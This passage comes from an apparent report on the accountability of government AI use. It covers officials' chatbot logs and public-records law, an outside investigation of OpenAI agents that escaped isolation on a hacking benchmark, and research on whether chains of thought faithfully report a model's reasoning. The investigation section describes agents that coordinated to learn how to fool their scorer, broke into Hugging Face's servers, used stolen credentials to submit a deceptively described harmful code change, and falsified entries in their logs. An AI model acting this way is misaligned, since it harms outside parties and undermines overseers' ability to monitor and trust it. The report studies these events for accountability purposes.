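KNKX and Cascade PBS, the public broadcasters that had obtained the logs, asked the city for comment in December 2025, and officials soon began fact-finding with an independent investigator. Lund called the allegations very serious. She said there was more context than appeared at face value and that she would reserve judgement.

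Andrew Hamilton, a procurement-fraud lawyer, told KNKX that intentional bias in a contract is usually hard to prove, because governments have wide discretion over what they require and biased requirements can be highly technical. A demand for ten years of financial viability looks like ordinary caution to anyone who reads only the published requirements. In the prompt, however, the employee stated the purpose of the demand, which is the kind of evidence that Kleinberg and colleagues said discrimination cases lack.

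The transcript is evidence of what one employee was trying to do, but it does not establish why the committee scored the bids as it did or whether VertexOne would have won anyway. Staff preferred VertexOne's product before the employee wrote the requirements, and KNKX found no sign that the employee had a financial interest in any bidder. To find out whether the two copied requirements changed the result, an investigator would need the committee's scores and perhaps a second scoring that left those requirements out.

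Even so, the inquiry came far closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in Kingsland did. The transcript gave an outside investigator something specific to ask about, and the city could impose consequences.

### Requests that governments refused

Other governments have treated the same kind of transcript as private. WITF, a Pennsylvania public broadcaster, asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*. The office said the chats were both notes and working papers for an employee's own use and internal deliberations that preceded a decision.

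In early 2026 the state's Office of Open Records, an independent body that hears appeals, largely agreed. According to the National Law Review, the office accepted that certain conversations one employee never shared were personal working papers. It rejected that argument for conversations that officials had shared or reviewed during a trial of the software. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, reads the decision to mean that every AI chat is presumed public until an agency proves an exemption.

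The state released a single log. An employee had asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on reforming local land-use rules, and then asked whether other states had succeeded with such reforms. The governor's later housing plan used similar language. His administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan, and WVIA acknowledges that housing advocates commonly make the same proposals. A reader would need the planners' other sessions and drafts, as well as this log, to see where the wording came from.

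Shapiro's policy allows staff to use generative AI only for drafts that a person reviews before publication. WVIA points out that this rule, intended as a safeguard, also strengthens the case for secrecy. If every chat is only preliminary drafting, the state can argue that nearly all of them are exempt, and the public cannot check whether anyone reviewed the drafts.

The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, describes two further refusals. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) refused to release prompts and responses it had used in making policy, citing Exemption 5, the federal exemption for advice and drafts. The requester, the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, had already sued HUD in June 2025 over records of AI use. The National Law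 Review found no ruling in that case on whether prompts are agency records. The city of Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's chats. Like HUD, it cited the deliberative process, along with a state exemption for work that staff prepare for elected officials.

The exemption for staff work is hard to apply to chatbots. Its purpose is clear when an aide researches a question for a council member, but a mayor may use a chatbot without an aide. Colorado's courts would then have to decide whether software can take the place of staff under the exemption.

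In September 2026 Zansberg wrote that no court had yet published a decision applying a federal or state records law to officials' chatbot conversations. He thinks existing principles favour disclosure, but the summary of his article on Reason lists poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege as likely obstacles.

### A record or a passing note

The first unsettled question is whether a prompt counts as a record. The case for counting it seems stronger when an official pastes the chatbot's answer into an ordinance, and so uses it to write part of a law, than when the official reads the answer and forgets it, which is much like looking up a word.

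According to the National Law Review, many chats would count as agency records, unlike the browsing histories in *Cause of Action Institute v. OMB*, because an employee who asks for a draft and puts it in a report has clearly relied on it. Saving the output to an agency drive or emailing it to a colleague strengthens the case for disclosure.

Washington State defines public records more broadly, to include any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. *Navigating the Digital Tide*, advice to the state's ports from the law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt, cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), where a court held that automatic logs of internet access were public records. The firm reasons that if such logs qualify, a prompt that somebody typed on purpose might too. North Carolina's law covers whatever officials make or receive in doing public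 business. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, concludes that the law therefore covers both the prompts officials make and the outputs they receive.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives the most direct guidance. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells public authorities that the Freedom of Information Act covers information staff generate with AI for work, and the prompts too, if the authority holds them. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. It can withhold material that is exempt under the Act, but it cannot withhold an answer merely because the chatbot got it wrong. It can warn the requester that the answer may be inaccurate.

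The Pennsylvania test depends on whether anyone else saw the chat. This protects an employee who is thinking aloud, but it would exclude the most informative transcripts. As far as the published accounts show, Spell wrote Kingsland's ordinances alone with ChatGPT, and the Bellingham employee had no reason to share a request to exclude a bidder. A test based on whether the output went into an official document would cover both transcripts.

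### The agency, the employee and the vendor

Most of these chats sit on a company's servers, often in an account that an employee opened. Under *Forsham v. Harris*, federal agencies need not fetch records they never obtained, so the National Law Review regards logs that only OpenAI holds as a hard case. But in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that keeping work emails in a private account does not by itself put them beyond the law. An agency's position is clearest when it buys accounts for its staff and can set retention periods and export the logs itself.

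In *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte* (2023), a North Carolina court applying state law reached nearly the opposite result from *Forsham*. The consulting firm Ernst & Young had surveyed city council members and kept their answers on its own servers. The city said it did not possess the answers, but its contract gave it the right to obtain data from the firm on request, and the court held that this right amounted to possession. *Coates' Canons* suggests that a chatbot's terms of use might give a government a similar right. If a county and a federal agency signed identical contracts for AI delegates, the public could therefore have a right to see the county's logs but not the agency's, even though the supplier held both on its servers.

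In practice, who can log in to a chatbot account matters more than who legally controls its records. Spell exported his own history, and some of the Washington transcripts end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, presumably after hearing about the reporters' request. In such cases, the person whose conduct is in question searches for the records, and nobody else may be able to tell whether anything is missing.

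The request in Bellingham produced no chats from elected officials, although Lund told Sanford that she had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her job. She said the software had saved nothing because she had not logged in. She described the work as "transitory" and said that she now makes sure to log in. An internet access log like those in *Belenski* might show that she had visited a chatbot, if it listed the sites, but it would not show what she asked.

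### How long a prompt has to last

Whether Lund should have kept her chats depends on what they were for. The Washington State Archivist advised in 2024 that staff who use a chatbot as a sounding board can treat the logs as transitory, under the category "Brainstorming and Collaborating". If somebody uses the output, how long to keep it depends on its content. To classify a chat, the Archivist recommends asking what it was about and why it took place. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt warn that an employee who closes a browser tab without saving the chat may have unlawfully destroyed a record, and suggest that agencies consider requiring staff to log in.

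North Carolina lets officials destroy many drafts and working papers after they approve the final version, if the drafts are "no longer necessary to support the analysis or conclusions of the official record". If a similar rule had applied to the chats behind Kingsland's data-centre ordinance, Spell might have deleted them after the vote on March 9, weeks before Floore complained and half a year before Hsieh asked. The only surviving official record would then have been the ordinance, which does not show who wrote it.

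These rules made sense when a draft was mostly a worse version of the final document. But a prompt can contain something that the final document was written to conceal. An employee who writes "without explicitly saying so" is telling the chatbot to keep the purpose out of the text, and an archivist who compared only the drafts would find nothing worth keeping. Employees also make the first decision about whether a chat was brainstorming, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to say it was.

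The UK guidance tells authorities to move official information out of the AI tool and into their own record systems, with suitable retention periods. This at least lets people other than the author find the chats, but it works only if the tool saved the conversation and staff move it.

### If the system itself had decided

If a county's AI delegate refused a heating grant and no official reviewed the refusal, several arguments for withholding or deleting transcripts would be much weaker. The log could hardly be an employee's personal working papers, because no employee wrote it as a note to herself. The North Carolina rule on drafts might not allow the county to delete it either, since the log might be the only support for the official conclusion. In a similar example from Coates' Canons, an employee uses a chatbot to help choose between qualified candidates, and its analysis may belong with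 the personnel records, which have their own retention period.

With an AI delegate, an improper purpose would also appear in a different part of the record. In Bellingham, an employee had to ask the chatbot for a biased requirement, and the request was buried among thousands of pages. An official who wanted an AI delegate to disfavour one neighbourhood could write that once in its standing instructions, and it would affect every application. A copy of those instructions could be more useful to the public than a thousand transcripts.

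Kingsland's $25 fee is the harder kind of error to find. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Spell asked for an annual charge, so searching his prompts for bad intentions would not have found it. Hsieh discovered the mistake by asking Gaddy, who knew what the rule was supposed to be. A county that let a delegate decide would still need people who know what the rules are supposed to be to check its decisions against them, even though those people would no longer handle applications.

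With an AI delegate, there would also be fewer people to question. Hsieh could ask Spell why the city had halted apartment building, and Spell's answer showed that the responsible official did not know. Spell advised asking GPT, but that would probably have produced only a plausible guess. If the county used a delegate, it would have to name in advance an official who must be able to explain the delegate's decisions. Otherwise, every applicant would get the same answer Hsieh did.

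## Reading the record of 1,200 AI agents: the Hugging Face investigation

One reporter could work through the 1,974 chatbot sessions that Kingsland's city manager released, but nobody could read the full record left by an accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in July 2026. Three outside researchers had six days on site to make sense of the record.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had exercises with no solution and used this message board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models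 and datasets, and got into its servers. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on July 13. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended as a product, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents were taking a test and had no authority over anybody's grant or contract. But OpenAI had stored their actions, messages and chains of thought, which is most of what a complete decision record would contain in the heating-grant case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It describes their methods and mistakes in unusual detail, so it also helps show how much outsiders can learn from a nearly complete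 record.

### What OpenAI handed over

The investigators worked mainly from two sources. The first was a copy of the message board, which OpenAI supplied as 1.2 million entries. Each entry could hold only a short text, so agents split longer files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimate that a few thousand more items remain among the entries they could not sort.

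The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. By matching the two, the investigators could trace a message on the board to the agent that sent it and see what that agent had written in its chain of thought just before.

In the terms of the Singapore Consensus, the record was auditable but barely legible. The agent that started the board began with a plea for help that ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent meant that the weakness it had to use could not produce the flag, because no other part of the program used the faulty output. Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar exercises. The investigators needed the surrounding transcript, and even then they made mistakes.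 Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

The record also lacked the time of each action, which an ordinary office log would include. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and the company told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for clock times in the transcripts, for instance where an agent had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. Large errors are most likely near the start and end of a transcript, where there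 were fewer known times to work from.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the investigators' first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had chosen. They asked for more and received about 200 more. OpenAI said it had found these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is good at finding activity the company already knows about, but it can miss other activity.

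The investigators used the message board to check how much was missing from the transcripts. If the set were complete, every message could be traced to a transcript. On their second visit, in early August, they drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then ran a larger version of the test, with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

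OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These were all the ExploitGym runs from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's address. The investigators picked another 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for their authors. It found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages, a likely author for six more, and no author for the last one.

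Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimate that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the board's activity, because many have gaps or end early. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, since with one failure in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. But the improvement since the second visit is far too large to be chance.

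Other auditors could copy the method, since it needs no special access to the model. It resembles Zhao's advice to compare an agent's log with a record from another source. For example, a county could draw 100 refusal letters at random and look for the log of the decision behind each one.

The test cannot reveal an agent that never used the board. Both OpenAI and the investigators found some agents passing files through outside services, although the investigators think this was a small part of the traffic. An earlier message board was lost, along with its messages, when OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6 while fixing a security problem. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were all small and obvious.

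Auditors usually worry that the operator will alter a log. In this case, the agents whose conduct the log recorded also posed that risk, so an agency that relies on a delegate's log would have to store it where the delegate cannot change it.

### Sixty-five years of reading

OpenAI did not let the investigators publish the exact length of the transcripts, but the time needed to read them can be roughly estimated by assuming an average of 2 million tokens per transcript, three-quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and a working year of 2,000 hours.

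- 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens
- 2.6 billion tokens × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words
- 1.95 billion words ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours
- 130,000 hours ÷ 2,000 = 65 working years

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because a reader could skim repetitive output but would have to slow down for code and for messages like the plea for help. At the same speed, three people reading ten hours a day for six days would read about 3.6 million tokens, or fewer than two of the 1,300 transcripts.

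Two archivists could listen to all of Nixon's tapes, but these agents produced so much text in less than a week that one person would need nearly as long to read it as to watch a year of body-camera footage from Washington's police.

### AI agents as readers

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. To answer a question such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, they ran what they call a sweep. The model went through every transcript in stretches short enough to process at once. For each stretch, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, searched the transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set and read selected passages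 themselves.

By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that rate, the model would process the 2.6 billion tokens in the example in six and a half minutes. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for using a company's models through software. OpenAI provided the credits free. Paying people $50 an hour for the 130,000 hours needed to read the same text once would cost $6.5 million.

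The AI readers were fast, but they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and they often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the researchers' own warning that this dependence could weaken the investigation. They had caught the AI readers in several errors:

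- One reader prepared a chart and left out a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early sweep for deception missed the falsified entries entirely. They came to light only on the third visit.
- An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

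The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the last of these cases, and it replied that the first reader might have made the episode sound too serious, because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the main fault of the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". It tended to accept the view of whichever agent it was reading about. An analyst with this habit is poorly suited to judging misconduct, since the agents usually had some justification for what they did.

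The investigators expect that other errors remain. To check a claim, they had to find the passage and read enough of the transcript to understand it, and they could do this for only a small share of claims. They added some anecdotes to the report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they no longer had the transcripts. In one of these, an agent seemed to agree to wreck its own chances to help the others, but the investigators could not confirm that it had done so.

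The investigators also could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. One reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack, and had cooperated there with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds. Reading about that cooperation at length might have made it more inclined to protect the agents in the transcripts. The investigators noticed no specific lie but are not confident that they would have. Critics regard the use of AI readers as the weakest part of the method, because it would fail in the case that matters most, when the models really were working together against their overseers.

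All the models the investigators describe using came from OpenAI. Running the same sweep with another company's model would be a useful further check. The two models could make the same mistake, but a person would know to look wherever they disagreed.

An AI reader's report that an agent wrote a certain sentence deserves more trust than its report that no agent did a certain thing. A person can look up the sentence in a few minutes, but nobody can confirm that something never happened without reading everything, and the early sweep for deception shows how wrong such a report can be. The investigators say they would understand a simpler incident with more confidence, because they could have read the material themselves. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

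### What happened, and why the agents said they did it

With those reservations, the investigators could reconstruct the incident almost hour by hour. The table lists the main events, including a few from before July 7 that rest largely on OpenAI's statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | An agent gains administrator access to OpenAI's software store, where agents are already leaving one another messages |
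| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage. OpenAI investigates and replaces the store |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts the tests. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an unsolvable exercise starts the main message board |
| July 9 | A second agent, with the same exercise and more computing budget left, takes over the first one's notes and begins assigning work to others |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
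| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds drop other projects to join in |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at about the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

The investigators still do not know why so many agents stopped on July 12, though they suspect that an outside process shut them down.

The finding on motive depends most on the chains of thought. The investigators found that the agents wanted to learn how their scorer worked so that they could fool it, and thought Hugging Face might have information about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written in July, relays OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag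 for any exercise. They didn't submit it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

OpenAI was not running any such check. As far as the investigators can tell, the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Someone who saw only the break-in would have had no reason to suspect that it began with the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be marked.

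To measure how common this motive was, the investigators had AI readers review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The readers found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' runs, 66 wanted credentials or equipment for general use, and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

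The percentages are rough. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see another's run to learn about the scorer. The motive itself is better supported, because it also appears in many individual messages and explains why agents kept working after they had the right answers. It is still a stated motive, and an agent's chain of thought may not reflect what actually drove it.

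The transcripts also contain the kind of deliberation that open-meetings laws are meant to make public. One agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over, and considered asking a researcher for a private dataset. It wondered whether this was appropriate and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The transcripts include both sides of the exchange and what each agent wrote to itself, a kind of record that a historian of the Federal Reserve would be very glad to have.

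More often, agents noted an objection and carried on. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Wijk and colleagues, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. The investigators describe one that refused outright, calling the activity malicious in its chain of thought. A search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which did so. This is one of the findings that depend on the AI readers having missed nothing, although an actual warning would probably have been discovered in other ways.

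OpenAI had the same records and more. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking through various systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The company was storing the evidence during that time. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is astonished by the outsiders' findings but writes that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, mostly confirmed what people already knew and did not answer most of the questions he cared about. Some of the difference comes from scope, since OpenAI's report covers the whole two months in 38 pages, while the outsiders spent 91 pages mainly on one week.

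### Questions that needed the model

The investigators considered whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The investigators found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises. They think these exercises pushed agents to search widely, which led the agents to the software store and then to one another.

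The explanation is convincing but rests on observation. To test it, a researcher could give the same model only solvable exercises and see whether a message board appeared. She could also tell some agents, truthfully, that nobody would read their transcripts, and count how many still tried to get into Hugging Face. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted investigators to be able to run hiring software so they could do similar tests.

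Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the model responsible for 95% of the attack. The company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could study everything the model had written and could not prompt it further.

In July, before the investigation began, METR had argued for much wider access than it received. According to The Decoder, it wants outside experts to be able to trace the causes of misbehaviour by running the models involved in a serious incident and analysing their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at leading AI companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

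### OpenAI's terms

The investigators had no legal right to any of the material, so they worked under conditions OpenAI had accepted. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents and the influence of ExploitGym. The first six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

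The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The investigation excluded two things OpenAI reported, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on to compromise more of the company's own systems after July 13.

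The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. A private version included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked places where they were unsure what an agent had meant. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained the research model. It commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

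They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report expressly mentions. That assurance is valuable, but readers have to take it on trust, as they do the paraphrases.

Critics of these terms think AI incidents need something like the National Transportation Safety Board, the U.S. agency that investigates air crashes. The board can subpoena records, and airlines cannot veto what it publishes. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access to the building, data, computing credits and any invitation to the next investigation. A company in that position can limit what outsiders see and still take credit for letting them in. Some critics therefore want the law to require an independent investigation of any incident above a certain severity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, told The Indian Express that a sandwich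 shop faces more safety bureaucracy than a company running thousands of agents.

The investigators respond that OpenAI widened their access when they asked. The planned two days became six, and the company raised the limit on their computing, made nine researchers available for detailed conversations and supplied the larger set of transcripts. They call the company very forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent. They took no payment apart from the credits.

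After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and on August 3 they sent it a list of the data they needed to check for gaps. They offered to continue without the data if they could say so in the report. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take too long, but supplied most of it twelve days later, after its own test had shown how much was missing. Without this data, the report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would not have mentioned the falsified entries. OpenAI was not obliged to change its decision and deserves credit for doing so.

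Wijk and colleagues also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to consider that risk. The same might be true of evaluators stationed permanently inside a company, or of an independent body that held its own copy of the logs, depending on who could dismiss them.

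Investigators with legal powers could still examine only incidents that somebody had reported. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports a bill on independent AI oversight, told The Indian Express that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies decide whether to report such incidents.

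## Whether the recorded reasoning explains the decision

The Hugging Face investigators worked out the agents' motives mainly from their chains of thought, which may not report what drove the attack. Anyone who reads an AI delegate's log has the same problem. In the heating-grant case, the log shows what the delegate did, and the letter and the chain of thought give its stated reason, that overtime took the household over the limit. Neither proves that the overtime produced the refusal. The delegate might have refused the application even without the overtime, or might not have counted overtime against an applicant with a different postcode.

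Even researchers often treat the stated reason as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers using chains of thought (CoT) also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

### Asking a question with and without a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model now picks D, the hint probably changed its answer, so she checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. She does this with 100 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the model's faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count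 because the hint had no visible effect.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). They put biases into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers to sample questions. The biases changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that criticizes the conclusions people draw from this work, accepts that the experiment refutes a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

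In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so longer reasoning did not indicate honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

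Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, the values set in training. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models did not have clearly higher rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests the gap could reflect his more explicit hints, changes to the model since Anthropic's test, or his broader definition of acknowledgment.

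The definition makes a large difference. Young scored the same cases in two ways. One method had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and had a panel of three other models judge unclear cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
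|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key attached to the question lists it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint probably shows the widest gap because a model can mention him without disclosing that it relied on him. A supplier that quotes a faithfulness rate for an AI delegate should therefore also explain how it decided what counted as faithful.

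The hint about an earlier answer ranks last or second to last under both methods, and the heating-grant delegate might encounter a very similar one. If the applicant's file from the previous winter contains a refusal, the refusal could influence the new decision without appearing in the new reasoning.

### What reaches the letter

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, which may explain some of the difference.

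A county that stored only its delegate's letters could therefore lose most of the admissions its log would have contained. It could lose some even if it stored everything it received, because several AI companies give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. If the summary omits the previous winter's refusal, nobody at the county can tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

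### Influences that arrive in documents

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but an AI delegate gets much of its information from databases and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters by giving 15 open-weight models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool's output, as though the model had looked up the user's emails.

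When an answer matched the user's leanings, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary of it.

The researchers calculate how often a model follows a preference without recording it as follows:

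unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without a record of it in the reasoning.

Instructions did not reliably fix the gap between the two routes. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed it in seven models, but the Qwen 3.5 models did this mostly by recording less about the user's message, rather than more about the tool.

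The pattern held for every model, although the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose what to look up, and political leanings differ from overtime rules. It also involved the kind of material that a benefits delegate routinely reads. If a supervisor's email in the case file complains about the cost of the grant scheme, the delegate may refuse more applications without mentioning the email.

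### What an omission proves

Critics of the hint test argue that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test assumes a model's internal computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. Every explanation leaves things out. For example, a caseworker who refuses a grant does not write down that she trusted the payslips to be genuine.

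The objection limits what a low faithfulness rate can prove, but some omissions matter more than others. The applicant needs to know if a factor the rules do not allow, such as her postcode, changed the result, but she does not need a list of everything that affected the decision.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) refines the test with two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step the model took. In METR's hypothetical example, a model receives the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but a reader can still see the calculation.

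An AI delegate's recorded reasoning is often enough for an investigator looking for misconduct, but it would not be enough for a letter refusing a grant, because an applicant given a false account of how the decision was reached may appeal on the wrong point.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds cases of the problem without them, including some in which the reasoning does not mention important parts of the decision. It also describes earlier work in which a model might answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. These cases show that the problem occurs in ordinary use, but not how often. Tools for examining a model's internal numbers gave no improvement in the paper's tests.

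### Work that a model has to write down

The hints in Anthropic's test were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything about them. METR's test included clues that took more work to use. It gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

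METR also tested whether each model could work out the clue when it had to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs the clue was too hard to work out that way, and METR found only three of those runs in which the model might have hidden both the clue and its working.

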